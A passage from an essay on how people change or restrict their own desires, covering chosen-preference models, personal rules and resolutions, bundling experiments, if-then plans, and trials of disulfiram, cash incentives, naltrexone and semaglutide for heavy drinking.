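In the habit models, desires change as a by-product of consumption. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people choose their preferences more directly, by adopting a worldview that shapes how they judge their experiences. What limits them is a trait called mindset flexibility. When a person considers a possible future, she judges it partly by the worldview she has now and partly by the one she would have then. Her valuation of taking action x under a new worldview is

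(1 − λ) × (its worth under the new worldview) + λ × (its worth under her present one).

λ is low for a flexible person and high for a rigid one. Each also knows that the worldview she adopts will govern what she does afterward.

For example, a lawyer with an ambitious outlook could adopt a domestic one. The table shows what each way of life would be worth to her under each outlook.

| | Long hours | Short hours |
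|---|---|---|
| Ambitious outlook | 4 | 0 |
| Domestic outlook | 1 | 8 |

If she stays as she is, she works long hours and gets 4. If she changes, she will work short hours, which are worth 8 to the person she would become and 0 to the person she is now. With λ at 0.3, she values the change at 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so she makes it. With λ at 0.7, she values it at 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so she doesn't. She changes if λ is below one half. Bernheim and colleagues prove more generally that a sufficiently rigid person never changes, provided her way of life looks better under her present worldview than under any other.

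The result is different if that condition fails. Suppose the domestic outlook would make long hours more pleasant too, so that the 1 in the table becomes a 5. The rigid lawyer still values the full change at only 2.4 and refuses it. But she could adopt a half-and-half outlook and keep working long hours, which would then be worth 4.5. She values that at 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.15, slightly more than the 4 she has now. Once she has the half-and-half outlook, short hours are worth 4 to her, so she would accept the full change, which she now values at 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2, compared with 4.5 for staying put.

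Bernheim and colleagues show that in such cases a person reaches the happier worldview in steps, even if she is rigid and foresees where the steps lead. How long it takes depends on λ and on how much she discounts the future. She can't rely on herself to stop, because another small shift would always make her current life more pleasant. The lawyer may end up with a life that she would have rated at 2.4 against 4 when she set out. This should reassure anyone who doubts that people with settled values can change, but a lawyer who foresaw the whole path might want to bind herself against taking the first step.

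The model understates how hard it is to change one's mind. In it, the lawyer's only obstacle is her attachment to her present view, and once she chooses a new one, she has it in the next period. Pascal's unbeliever had already decided in favour of belief, but he still needed holy water and masses to come to believe.

### Why choose a value one does not hold?

Suppose a woman who cares only about money could train herself to care about music instead. By her present standards this looks like a pure loss, since her later self will spend on concerts what she would have saved. And if she already cared about music for its own sake, she would not need to acquire that value. It seems to follow that nobody ever has a reason to adopt a new final goal. Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity also judges a change of goals by the agent's present goals.

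Many changes of desire escape this objection because they serve a goal the person already has. A smoker who wants to lose her taste for cigarettes already values her health, which the craving endangers. Her wish is what philosophers call a second-order preference, a preference about one's own preferences. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that economists should collect data on such preferences when they judge people's welfare, because they show what people identify with and who they wish to become. Even Pascal's unbeliever fits this pattern, since he starts from an ordinary wish to be happy.

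This reply doesn't cover preferences that rest on nothing further, which Strohmaier and Messerli call fundamental in *Preference Change* (2023). They argue that fundamental preferences sometimes change, against the view that people only gain information. On that view, someone who decides to write a book after learning that the subject lacks one may have wanted to fill such a gap all along. But even if fundamental preferences change, a change can happen to a person without her having had a reason to bring it about, so the puzzle about choosing such a change remains.

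In the model of chosen preferences, the lawyer has a reason to change what she wants because she gives some weight, 1 − λ, to how life will look to the person she becomes. If λ were 1, she would never have a reason to change. The model assumes this weight but gives no reason why anyone ought to have it. It also requires a common scale on which 8 under one outlook is more than 4 under another. A person who accepts both assumptions has some reason to adopt any outlook that would make her happy enough, including one she now finds contemptible. Many people would refuse a pill that made them blissfully content to count blades of grass, and their refusal doesn't seem to be mere stubbornness.

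In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people who work towards a value they do not yet fully hold. She argues that they are neither choosing by their old values nor leaping to new ones without a reason. One example is a student in a music appreciation class who hopes to come to love classical music but struggles to stay awake through a symphony, so she promises herself some chocolate if she listens to the end. She needs the bribe because she does not yet love the music, but she wants more than chocolate, which she could buy without listening to the symphony.

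Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning they anticipate a value she has yet to acquire. They draw partly on things she already cares about, such as the chocolate, and partly on a value she knows she grasps poorly. She would be disappointed in herself if she finished the course with a good grade but no more feeling for music than before. As she listens, her grasp improves and she needs fewer bribes. A novice preparing to take religious vows may be in much the same position.

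This account describes how people take up music, parenthood or a religion better than either of the other replies, because it doesn't require them to know in advance what the new value will be worth. For the same reason, they can't use it to judge whether the value is worth having. A recruit to a cult may also sense that there is something she doesn't yet understand and trust that she will later. Callard shows that aiming at a new final value can be reasonable, but the aspirant takes a risk that someone who only wants to lose a craving does not.

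### Has the smoker's preference changed?

Becker and Murphy would object to using their theory to support the case for changing preferences, because they insist that the addict's preferences are stable. The smoker who came home after a year away has the same function u as before, but S has changed, and S enters the function much as her income or the price of cigarettes enters her choice. Mongin describes this as a methodological principle in economics, that one should assume tastes have changed only as a last resort. If Becker and Murphy are right, the most fully worked-out mechanism in this section changes the smoker's circumstances, not her preferences.

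Whether her preferences have changed depends on which preferences one means. Her ranking of whole situations, such as smoking with a large stock or abstaining with a small one, has stayed the same, and so has whatever she ultimately cares about. But if she were offered a packet of cigarettes tonight, she would want it less than she would have a year ago, even though the packet, its price and her beliefs about smoking are the same. By an ordinary standard, that is a change in what she wants. Strohmaier and Messerli treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, and the fading of a craving is clearly a change in such a state. One could redescribe the craving as a cost of abstaining, but then any loss of desire would count as a fall in costs, and the distinction between changing preferences and changing costs would be useless.

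Becker and Murphy argue that the dispute is about more than words. Schelling and Elster describe a person divided against herself, who makes commitments in her better moments to weaken the self that gives in. In the rational addiction model, she follows one consistent plan and discounts the future at a constant rate, which is Strotz's harmony case. She would therefore pay nothing for a device that only put cigarettes out of her reach. Becker and Murphy compare a smoker who says she wants to quit but can't to a single person who says he wants to marry but can't. They argue that each will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs.

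As evidence that smokers look ahead, they cite an estimate that Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per head eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. A sharper test is whether people smoke less today when they expect higher prices later. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that the evidence for this in earlier studies was very fragile. Using monthly data on tax increases that American states had passed but not yet put into effect, it found strong evidence that smoking fell once an increase was announced.

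Smokers therefore take some account of the future. But a smoker who knows they have present bias also looks ahead, so the result doesn't establish that smokers carry out their plans consistently. Elster objects that many addicts are ambivalent and want help controlling themselves, which someone following a consistent plan would not need. Without some such ambivalence, it is hard to explain why the Denver doctors put their licences at risk to stay off cocaine.

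The idea of a habit stock doesn't depend on constant discounting, and may be more useful without it. A smoker with present bias can plan to run her stock down and then fail to start, because the first weeks are the worst and starting now always means facing them immediately. She might reasonably want to restrict her options for a year, until the stock has fallen below the threshold, and have little use for the restriction afterwards.

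## The case for resolutions and personal rules

The smoker who wants cigarettes out of her reach for a year could instead resolve not to smoke for a year and keep that resolution. She would not need anyone to lock the cigarettes away, or need to lose her craving first. Several philosophers think people can bind themselves this way, and Ainslie has proposed a mechanism for how they do it.

A person whose resolution held would not have to give up anything for a commitment device. The day before the choice between 6 and 10, a sophisticated person would give up as much as 2 to make sure that she waits. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argues that she should instead be a resolute chooser, someone who adopts the best plan and carries it out even though she would choose differently if she were deciding afresh. She then gets the 10 and keeps the 2. She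 also keeps her options open, so she can still use her savings in an emergency instead of having them in a locked account.

These are good reasons to want to be resolute, but they don't show that anyone can be, or that it is rational to stick to a plan one would now prefer to drop.

### The dispute with Elster

In Verbeek's example, Ulysses is leaving the office and decides that if his friends call to him from the bar, he will wave and say he'll see them another night. Elster would tell him to take a different route home. Verbeek agrees that a detour would keep him out of the bar, but objects that the decision itself then plays no role. We ordinarily think that deciding to go home gives a man a reason to go home, but on Elster's account only the detour makes a difference.

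The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro tried to give the decision weight without letting anyone choose against his own preference. He suggested that a genuine decision removes the other option, as a locked door would. Verbeek replies that this would make deciding a perfect cure for weakness of will. It would also mean that a man who ended up in the bar had never really decided to go home, so nobody could accuse him of inconsistency. So Shapiro's account doesn't explain why Ulysses shouldn't go into the bar.

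Verbeek builds his own answer on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of planning. People are short of time and make mistakes under pressure, so they settle some matters early. Someone who plans to attend a conference has ruled out a faculty meeting at the same hour, though she hasn't decided which sessions to attend. Plans are useful only if people don't keep reopening them, so a person carries on with a plan by default and needs a reason to reconsider it.

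Ulysses trusts the judgement he makes at the office because outside the bar he will have to decide in a hurry, with his friends shouting at him. Verbeek adds that Ulysses has no reason to reconsider when he gets there, because he already knew that his friends would call and that he would want to join them. Even if they took him by surprise, he would have to decide on the spot, and the risk of a mistake would count in favour of keeping to the plan.

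Like Elster, Verbeek recommends a commitment device if Ulysses expects to be unable to act on his decision at all. They disagree about a man who could keep to his plan but will prefer not to.

Another objection is that a decision alone cannot create a reason. If going home was the worse choice a minute ago, it seems odd that deciding to do it could make it the better one. The philosopher John Broome holds that a decision creates no reason, and that Ulysses is only required either to go home or to change his mind. But then Ulysses can meet the requirement by changing his mind outside the bar. Govert den Hartogh compares the earlier decision to a doctor's orders, which a patient follows because the doctor is better placed to judge. Verbeek largely accepts this for Ulysses but denies that it covers every case. For example, a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children decides that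 Jane will get it if a coin lands tails. When the coin lands tails, fairness requires her to give Jane the treat, but only because she had made that decision.

The example shows that decisions can create reasons, but the mother's decision matters because it affects what is fair between her children. Ulysses' decision has no such effect on anyone. The comparison with a doctor seems the better defence of his going home, but it holds only while he has reason to think the earlier judgement was sounder.

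### Regret and reconsideration

In "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998), Bratman adds a test for when to keep a plan. The person should ask how she will look back on the choice at the end of the plan. A dieter expects that she will later be glad if she refuses dessert and regret it if she gives in. This anticipated regret helps keep the plan stable.

Bratman's test gives a different answer in a puzzle devised by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. The prize is for the intention alone, and the winner has the money before it is time to drink. By Bratman's test, the winner should not drink, because she would regret it afterwards. McClennen's reasoning seems to favour drinking, since the plan that included it was the best one available. Bratman's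 view is easier to accept here, but it rules out some useful plans, because a person who knows she won't drink the toxin can hardly intend to.

Verbeek objects that regret gives Ulysses no special reason to decide early, because he can anticipate the same regret when he is outside the bar. This objection seems right about making the plan, but it is less damaging to Bratman's claim about keeping it, provided Ulysses can still think clearly enough to anticipate regret once his friends are calling.

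Richard Holton, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), thinks that temptation usually works by changing a person's judgement about what is best. By the time a drinker who resolved to stop at two glasses reaches for a third, he thinks a third is a good idea, so telling him to do what he judges best won't help. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as giving up a resolution too readily, rather than as acting against one's better judgement, as people often describe it. He defines strength of will as the ability not to reopen a resolution. The drinker may remind himself why he resolved to stop at two, but he should not treat the matter as undecided, because the wine and the company have already altered his judgement.

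Sometimes a person should reconsider a resolution. Schelling's smoker, for example, has good reason to do so when he learns that he is terminally ill. Holton accepts this and asks only for a habit of reconsidering at the right times. But a tempted person is also inclined to believe that now is the right time.

Ainslie objects instead that refusing to reconsider can't explain every case. People sometimes keep a resolution after thinking it over with the temptation in front of them, or even make one at that moment. He quotes William James's description of an effort of will in which "both alternatives are steadily held in view". Diverting attention does help for a while. In experiments Ainslie describes, Walter Mischel and his colleagues asked young children to wait for a food they preferred. The children held out longer when they had something to play with or think about, and one said he wouldn't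 eat the marshmallows because they were mouldy. But an adult giving up drink has to hold out for much longer than the children's fifteen minutes, and will think about drinking many times.

Ainslie is also dissatisfied with the idea that willpower is like a muscle, which tires with use and grows with exercise. It doesn't explain why the same person can be good at resisting cigarettes and bad at resisting food. In later experiments, people showed less self-control when they merely expected a demanding task, so exhaustion can't be the whole explanation.

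### How a personal rule works

Ainslie's own explanation starts from the fact that people can't be sure what they will do later, so they look to their present conduct for evidence. A drinker who gets drunk tonight may come to expect more lapses. The prospect of long-term sobriety is then worth less to her tomorrow, and she has less reason to refuse the next drink. Once she understands this, she sees that her long-term sobriety depends partly on what she does tonight.

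Ainslie compares a person's successive selves to countries that avoid using even one nuclear weapon because doing so might lead to general nuclear war. A country that breaks the truce risks retaliation. If a person breaks a resolution today, tomorrow's self may stop cooperating because she no longer expects the cooperation to last. The effect is much the same as retaliation, even though she has no wish to punish today's self.

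Suppose a person must choose between 6 now and 10 a day later every day for five days, and she values any delayed reward at half its amount. If she considers only today's choice, she still prefers the 6, because the 10 tomorrow is worth 5 to her now. If she decides all five choices together today, taking the early reward each time is worth 6 + 4 × 3 = 18 and waiting each time is worth 5 × 5 = 25, so she prefers to wait.

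The table compares her with two other people who also face 6 against 5 when they make each choice separately. One follows Ainslie's smooth discount curve, which divides a reward's value by 1 plus the delay in days. The other halves a reward's value for each day of delay, so has no present bias.

| Choices settled together | Half weight on all later rewards: take / wait | Smooth curve: take / wait | Halved each day: take / wait |
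|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 5 | 6 / 5 | 6 / 5 |
| 2 | 9 / 10 | 9 / 8.33 | 9 / 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 / 15 | 11 / 10.83 | 10.5 / 8.75 |
| 4 | 15 / 20 | 12.5 / 12.83 | 11.25 / 9.38 |
| 5 | 18 / 25 | 13.7 / 14.5 | 11.63 / 9.69 |

Bundling makes waiting the better choice for the first person once the bundle covers two days, and for the second person once it covers four. It never does for the third person, because adding days raises both totals by the same proportion.

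Ainslie argues that the β model predicts bundling only weakly. This differs from the first column because the column assumes a person who, apart from a bias towards the present, doesn't discount the future at all, and he thinks people have to learn that kind of patience. If they start out discounting steeply at a constant rate, later rewards add almost nothing to a bundle. In his example, ten rewards arrive at regular intervals, and the first is worth 1 at the time of choice. The ten together are worth only 1.11 under constant discounting but 3.08 on the smooth curve.

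The first person could cheat by taking the 6 today and resolving to wait on the other four days. That is worth 6 + 4 × 5 = 26, more than the 25 she gets by waiting every day. Making an exception "just this once" is always the most attractive plan, provided she can believe that she will wait on the remaining days.

A personal rule works by making it hard to believe. Let p be the chance that she waits on each later day if she waits today, and q the chance if she takes the 6. Seen from today, a later day is worth 5 if she waits and 3 if she doesn't. So the two choices are worth

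waiting today: 5 + 4 × (3 + 2p)

taking the 6: 6 + 4 × (3 + 2q).

Waiting is better if 8 × (p − q) is more than 1, which means a lapse would lower her chance of waiting by more than 12.5 percentage points. If a lapse would lower it from 0.9 to 0.6, waiting is worth 24.2 and taking the 6 is worth 22.8.

A rule of this kind is safest when the series has no known end. On the fifth day she has no later choices to protect, so she takes the 6. If she foresees that, she knows her choice on the fourth day can't affect the fifth, so she takes the 6 then too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, including today. A drinker has no known last evening to reason back from, and neither does someone who treats the five days as part of a longer test of her patience.

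### Is a rule just a private penalty?

In the last example, a lapse gains her 1 today but loses her 2.4 in expected later value. This looks much like the fines in earlier examples, except that she loses self-trust instead of money, so a critic could say that a personal rule is a commitment device too. Elster could accept this without admitting that people ever choose against their preferences, because on the day, taking everything into account, she prefers to wait.

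The critic is mostly right about how the rule works, and in this respect Ainslie's account is quite unlike Verbeek's, in which Ulysses would still rather be in the bar. But nobody else enforces this penalty, and it exists only while she regards today's choice as a precedent. A saver, by contrast, can't cancel a bank's withdrawal fee by deciding that her birthday doesn't count. A personal rule changes a person's belief about her own future conduct, while the rewards and her taste for them stay the same.

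Resolutions may instead work because people dislike breaking their word, even to themselves. If that dislike lowered the value of taking the 6 by 1.5, to 4.5, she would wait. She would then be acting on a preference, and the resolution would work only because she already had that preference.

A thought experiment that Ainslie developed with John Monterosso helps separate these explanations. An angel tells a woman who is trying to quit smoking that, whatever she does today, she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow. She then has no reason to refuse a cigarette now. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. In both cases, today's choice doesn't affect how likely she is to smoke later, so it can't serve as a precedent. Ainslie infers that abstaining had been worthwhile because of its value as a precedent. Someone who hated breaking her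 word would still refuse. Many people probably have some of both motives, and readers who feel uneasy about the harmless cigarette may be noticing their own dislike of breaking their word.

### Loopholes and rigidity

Because the penalty depends on how a person classifies her choice, a tempted person looks for a classification that avoids it. Ainslie's example is an alcoholic who reasons that drinking on New Year's Eve won't affect the rest of the year. She may then reason the same way about her birthday, other people's birthdays, and eventually Saturdays. A rule against all drinking is easier to defend than a rule against drinking too much, because the line between some and none is clear. Dieters have no such line, since they have to eat. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers eventually quit for good, about half of alcoholics recover, and only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight in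 the long term. This fits his account, though hunger also differs from a craving for nicotine in other ways.

He gives the same explanation for why groups for recovering addicts tell members to admit that they are helpless, though this can sound like a reason not to try. A member who thinks she can control her drinking may make an exception, risking only a little of her credibility with herself, but she has no reason to consider one if she believes that any exception will end in collapse.

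Treating every exception as a possible precedent closes loopholes, but it may also lead a person to refuse exceptions that would do her good. Ainslie has long warned that heavy reliance on rules can make people compulsive, and that a miser or a person with anorexia may be trapped by a rule that once served some purpose. Personal rules also differ in this respect from the plans that Verbeek defends. A sensible planner reconsiders when she learns something new, whereas someone whose self-trust depends on an unbroken record has a motive not to, even when the new information is good.

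### Experiments with series of rewards

Bundling can affect choice without any resolution. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave rats one lever that delivered a small amount of sugar water at once and another that delivered a larger amount after three seconds. The rats chose the larger amount more often when a single press delivered the chosen reward three times in a row than when they chose before each delivery. Rats presumably don't make resolutions, so the result supports the arithmetic of bundling but does not test the self-prediction.

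In 2001, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello offered students a series of five choices between a smaller, earlier sum of money and a larger, later one. Far more students chose the larger sums when one decision settled all five choices than when they expected to make each choice separately. The same pattern appeared with slices of pizza. A third group expected to choose separately but also read that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups.

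A later experiment offered students a choice between money in one day and more money in ten days, repeated every two weeks. Smokers became more patient when they had to make the whole series of choices at once, and also when they only read the suggestion about their future choices. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, found four bundling experiments, three of which reduced discounting. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* reports that bundling had a larger effect on losses than on gains among cigarette smokers. This is encouraging for resolutions to quit smoking, because its delayed effects are mostly losses.

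The suggested condition comes closest to a personal rule, since nothing forces the students to be consistent, but it is also the easiest to criticize. In *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?*, Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues (2018) point out that Kirby and Guastello stated their own hypothesis to the students as a fact, so the students may have been trying to please them. Kirby and Guastello also never collected the later choices they had told the students to expect. In the condition where one choice settles the whole series, the student can't give in later, so that condition resembles a commitment device.

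Ainslie and colleagues ran a more careful experiment with 230 students, who each made 70 decisions between a sum of $10 to $300 and a larger sum 28 days later. Some students chose one pair at a time. Others saw two or three pairs together, spaced 35 days apart, and in some sessions they could choose differently in each pair. The researchers estimated that constant-rate discounting best described 29.5% of choices when pairs were shown singly and 73.7% when they were shown in a series.

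This is good evidence that seeing choices as a series makes people more consistent. It doesn't show that they became more patient, because the estimated discount rates did not change significantly. The students also made every choice in one sitting, so nobody had to face the second or third temptation when it arrived. Together, the experiments support the claim that people value a series differently from its parts, but they provide much less evidence that someone who resolves to wait will still do so a month later.

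### If-then plans

Psychologists have many times tested plans like Ulysses' decision to wave if his friends call, which they call implementation intentions. Such a plan specifies a situation and a response, whereas a goal such as "drink less" specifies only a result. The plan is meant to help the person notice the situation more easily and respond without deliberating.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests of planning and found benefits for thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Plans worked better when people put them in explicit if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the average effect was 0.36 standard deviations overall and 0.27 for behaviour. An effect of 0.27 would put the average planner ahead of about 61% of people without a plan. One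 correction for bias in the published studies cut the overall estimate to 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.22. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies published up to 2025 with 12,957 participants, also finds a small-to-medium effect.

Results vary a lot around the averages. The Behavioral Scientist describes a study of 114 women at an English medical practice, in which 92% of those who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening attended, against 69% of the others. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 primary, researchers ran a trial with 287,228 registered Democrats, telephoning some to ask how they would get to the polls. Turnout was 43.8% among those assigned to a call and 42.9% among those who were not. The estimated effect on the people the calls reached was 4.1 percentage points.

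These studies mostly concern people who wanted to do something but might have forgotten or put it off. The women in the screening study, for instance, were already highly motivated. Ulysses, by contrast, will remember his plan when he is outside the bar but will want to break it. An if-then plan may still help him by giving him something to do before he starts to deliberate, but a result about booking appointments is weak evidence that it would.

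## How to tell a changed desire from a restricted choice

If Ulysses waves to his friends in the bar and walks on, they can't tell why. He may have lost his taste for drink, he may be keeping to his plan, or he may have bet a colleague a month's wages that he would go straight home. To find out, they would have to change something and see whether he still walks past.

The test for a changed desire depends on what counts as a changed preference. Suppose a drinker stays sober because she has taken a drug that will make her vomit if she drinks. On the view Verbeek attributes to Elster, a person prefers whatever they would choose, so she now prefers sobriety and the drug has changed her preference. By that standard, every effective penalty changes preferences. One way to avoid this result is to describe the options more fully. She would always have turned down a drink followed by vomiting, and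 she still ranks an ordinary drink above none, so on this description her preferences have not changed.

The tests below use the ordinary standard for a changed preference. By that standard, the smoker's preference had changed after her year away, because she wanted a cigarette less even though its availability, its cost and her beliefs about it were the same. Becker and Murphy could accept the result of every test and still say that only her circumstances had changed.

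### Four tests

In the earlier example, the person choosing between 6 now and 10 tomorrow may be waiting because taking the 6 carries a penalty or because the 6 has become less appealing.

In the removal test, someone cancels the penalty. In the belief test, the penalty stays in place, but she comes to think it is gone. In either test, she goes back to taking the 6 only if the penalty was holding her back.

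The price test measures what she would pay to keep the penalty or escape it. If the penalty is restraining her, she would pay up to 2 to keep it the day before, as she would for any device that secured the 10, and up to 1 to remove it on the day. Someone whose appetite has faded would pay nothing on either day. In the craving test, which is more direct, researchers ask how much she wants the forbidden thing and watch whether she turns to a substitute.

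| Test | Restricted option | Changed preference | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the constraint | Old behaviour returns | New behaviour lasts | New behaviour lasts while the resolution holds |
| Change her belief about the sanction | Behaviour follows the belief | No effect | No effect |
| Ask what she would pay | Pays to keep it beforehand and to escape it when tempted | Pays nothing | Pays nothing beforehand if she trusts herself |
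| Measure craving and substitution | Craving continues and she looks for substitutes | Craving falls and she doesn't | Craving continues, and she uses only substitutes her resolution allows |

The belief test works only for penalties, because an empty cupboard restricts a person whatever she believes. In the price test, a willingness to pay shows that she is still tempted, but not that she would give in. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, for example, pays to avoid a cake she would never have ordered.

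### Disulfiram as a threat

Treatments for heavy drinking are good cases for these tests, because some attach a penalty to drinking and others are supposed to weaken the desire for it. Disulfiram attaches a penalty by blocking an enzyme that helps the body break down alcohol, so a patient who drinks usually flushes, vomits and feels her heart race. This mechanism should not make her want a drink less, except through fear of that reaction.

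*Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) pooled 22 randomised trials with 2,414 patients. When patients knew what they were taking, disulfiram did better than the comparison treatment by 0.70 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.93). In blinded trials, the difference was 0.01 (−0.29 to 0.32).

A patient in a blinded trial of disulfiram knows that she might be taking the drug, so she has reason to fear a drink even if her pill is a placebo. Because both groups face this threat, Skinner and colleagues predicted that blinded trials would find no difference between them. The null result suggests that the chemical adds little to the threat, not that the drug stops working when patients don't know they have taken it.

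A complete test of belief would need four groups, because some of the patients taking disulfiram and some of those not taking it would be told that they were on the drug, and the rest would be told that they were not. It would be unethical to give people the drug without their knowledge, since they would fall ill at their first drink. A year-long trial of 605 men, published by Fuller and colleagues in 1986, had the other three groups. One group took a normal dose of 250 mg and another took 1 mg, too little to have any effect. The researchers told both groups that they were taking disulfiram. The third group took a vitamin and knew that they were not taking disulfiram.

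If fear keeps the men from drinking, the two groups who believed they were on disulfiram should do equally well, and better than the men on the vitamin. The two groups did equally well, but no better than the vitamin group. In the full-dose group 18.8% stayed abstinent throughout, compared with 19.3% of the rest. Skinner and colleagues attribute this to patients not taking their pills, because only 20% of the 577 men who finished the trial had complied with the treatment. A man who plans to drink can stop taking the pills beforehand.

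Supervision makes it harder for patients to skip disulfiram. In open trials where a relative, friend or staff member oversaw the pill-taking, the drug's advantage was 0.82 standard deviations. Without supervision it was 0.26, and the confidence interval included zero. The supervisor's company and support don't seem to explain the larger advantage, since disulfiram also came out ahead in eight of the ten trials that supervised both groups. The effective restriction appears to be the drug combined with someone who makes sure the patient takes it.

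Differences in supervision also weaken the comparison between open and blinded trials. None of the seven blinded comparisons had full supervision, while most of the open trials did. The gap is smaller in the fairer comparison with unsupervised open trials, which had an effect size of 0.26, against 0.01 for the blinded comparisons, and the confidence intervals overlap. Patients and researchers in open trials may also hope for a particular result, which could inflate the apparent effect of any treatment. Six of the 22 trials met none of the six quality criteria that Skinner and colleagues applied. A later review of drug and psychological treatments, *Treatment interventions to maintain abstinence from alcohol in primary care*, found only limited evidence that disulfiram supports abstinence.

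Demand for disulfiram is in some ways better evidence of how it works. When Danish researchers recruited for a trial in which some patients would not get the drug, 158 people refused to join, 63 of them because they wanted to be treated with it. Someone who no longer wanted to drink would not need a pill that makes people ill when they drink.

### Paying to stay sober in Chennai

Patients on disulfiram also get medical attention, and many get counselling. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, studied a simpler incentive, cash. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, visited an office each evening and took a breath test. Some received 90 rupees (about $1.50) per visit whatever the result. Others received 120 rupees if they were sober and 60 if they were not. A third group tried the sobriety incentive for three days and then chose each week between it and a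 flat payment.

The incentive paid 120 rupees on a sober day and 60 on any other day. About half the men chose it over a flat payment of 120 rupees, which always paid at least as much. About a third chose it over a flat payment of 150, giving up 30 rupees on every sober day and 90 on every other day, out of earnings of about 300 a day. A man who had lost interest in daytime drinking would have taken the larger sum, so these men seem to have expected temptation and wanted a reason to resist it. Some may have been trying to please the researchers, although Schilbach points out that people in most similar studies show much less demand for such incentives.

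The men's choices also depended on how sober they were when they chose. In the last round, a man at the control group's average blood alcohol level was about ten percentage points less likely than a sober man to accept the most costly incentive. This fits the prediction that people value a constraint when they are calm and want to escape it when they are tempted. But the incentive may just have been more useful to men who could arrive sober.

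The payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, from 39%. Before the visit, the men had about one drink fewer than the control group's three or so. But over the whole day they drank only 0.3 drinks fewer than the control group's 5.65, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. About one man in ten put off his first drink from late morning until the evening. The incentive covered only the hours before the breath test, and most of the drinking the men avoided then moved to the hours it didn't cover. Schilbach found no sign that the payments reduced drinking persistently.

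The payments did change how the men handled money. Men with a sobriety incentive saved about 12 rupees a day more at the office than the control group, who saved 20 rupees. Higher earnings and lower spending on alcohol could explain only about a quarter of the increase. Schilbach suggests that alcohol makes people more present-biased. If so, the payments left the desire to drink much as it was, but by keeping the men sober until the evening, they temporarily made them care more about the future. The same arrangement can therefore restrict one choice, in this case drinking, and change the preference behind another, in this case saving.

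### Naltrexone and the dulled drink

Disulfiram makes a drink worse by adding sickness, and naltrexone is said to make it worse by taking away some of the pleasure. Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, which contribute to the reward of drinking. This makes naltrexone harder to classify. Before her first sip, a patient may want the drink as much as ever, but she will get less pleasure from it, which resembles a penalty.

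After several dull evenings she may stop looking forward to drinking, which means her desire has changed too. Or she may only have learned that alcohol is dull while she is on naltrexone, in which case her craving should return as soon as she knows the drug has worn off. If her desire has faded, the craving should stay low at least until she has enjoyed a few drinks again.

Placebo-controlled trials can't separate these possibilities, but they do provide evidence that naltrexone doesn't work only as a threat. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which long-acting naltrexone reduced heavy drinking by about 1.2 days a month compared with placebo. If patients in both groups held the same beliefs about their injections, the drug itself must have caused the difference. Skinner and colleagues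 found that disulfiram did better than naltrexone in open trials, by 0.77 standard deviations. A supervised threat may therefore be more effective than a drug that makes alcohol less rewarding, even though the threat doesn't change the desire to drink.

### Semaglutide and craving

Semaglutide more plausibly changes what people want. It imitates GLP-1, a hormone involved in appetite, and doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity. As prescriptions rose, reports of patients craving alcohol less also increased.

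Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks to 48 adults who were not trying to drink less. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on drinking days, but they did not drink on fewer days. In a laboratory session that came close to a price test, the researchers set each participant's favourite drink in front of them and offered money for waiting up to 50 minutes. Semaglutide made no difference to whether people drank or how long they waited, but among the 25 people with complete data, those on the drug drank less once they started. At these doses, semaglutide may weaken the desire to keep drinking more than the desire to start.

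Klausen and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial, with 108 people who had obesity and were seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder. For 26 weeks, half received a weekly semaglutide injection and half a placebo, and everyone could attend cognitive behavioural therapy. At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjustment, the difference was 13.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 22.0), or about four days a month. Scores on a 30-point craving questionnaire fell by 9.2 points with semaglutide and 6.1 with placebo.

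The placebo group's reports may be unreliable. Patients in this group said they had cut their drinking by nearly half, but a blood marker of alcohol consumption did not fall on average. They may have told the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, and could have done the same on the craving questionnaire. The difference between the groups is better supported, because the marker did fall among patients on semaglutide.

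Neither trial found that people replaced alcohol with cigarettes. Among the 31 smokers in the trial by Klausen and colleagues, cigarette use changed by about the same amount in both groups, and scores for other drug use didn't differ. Among the 13 smokers in the trial by Hendershot and colleagues, those on semaglutide cut down on cigarettes more than the others. The samples are small, but the direction is the opposite of what happened in Chennai, where men who had a financial reason not to drink in the daytime drank in the evening instead.

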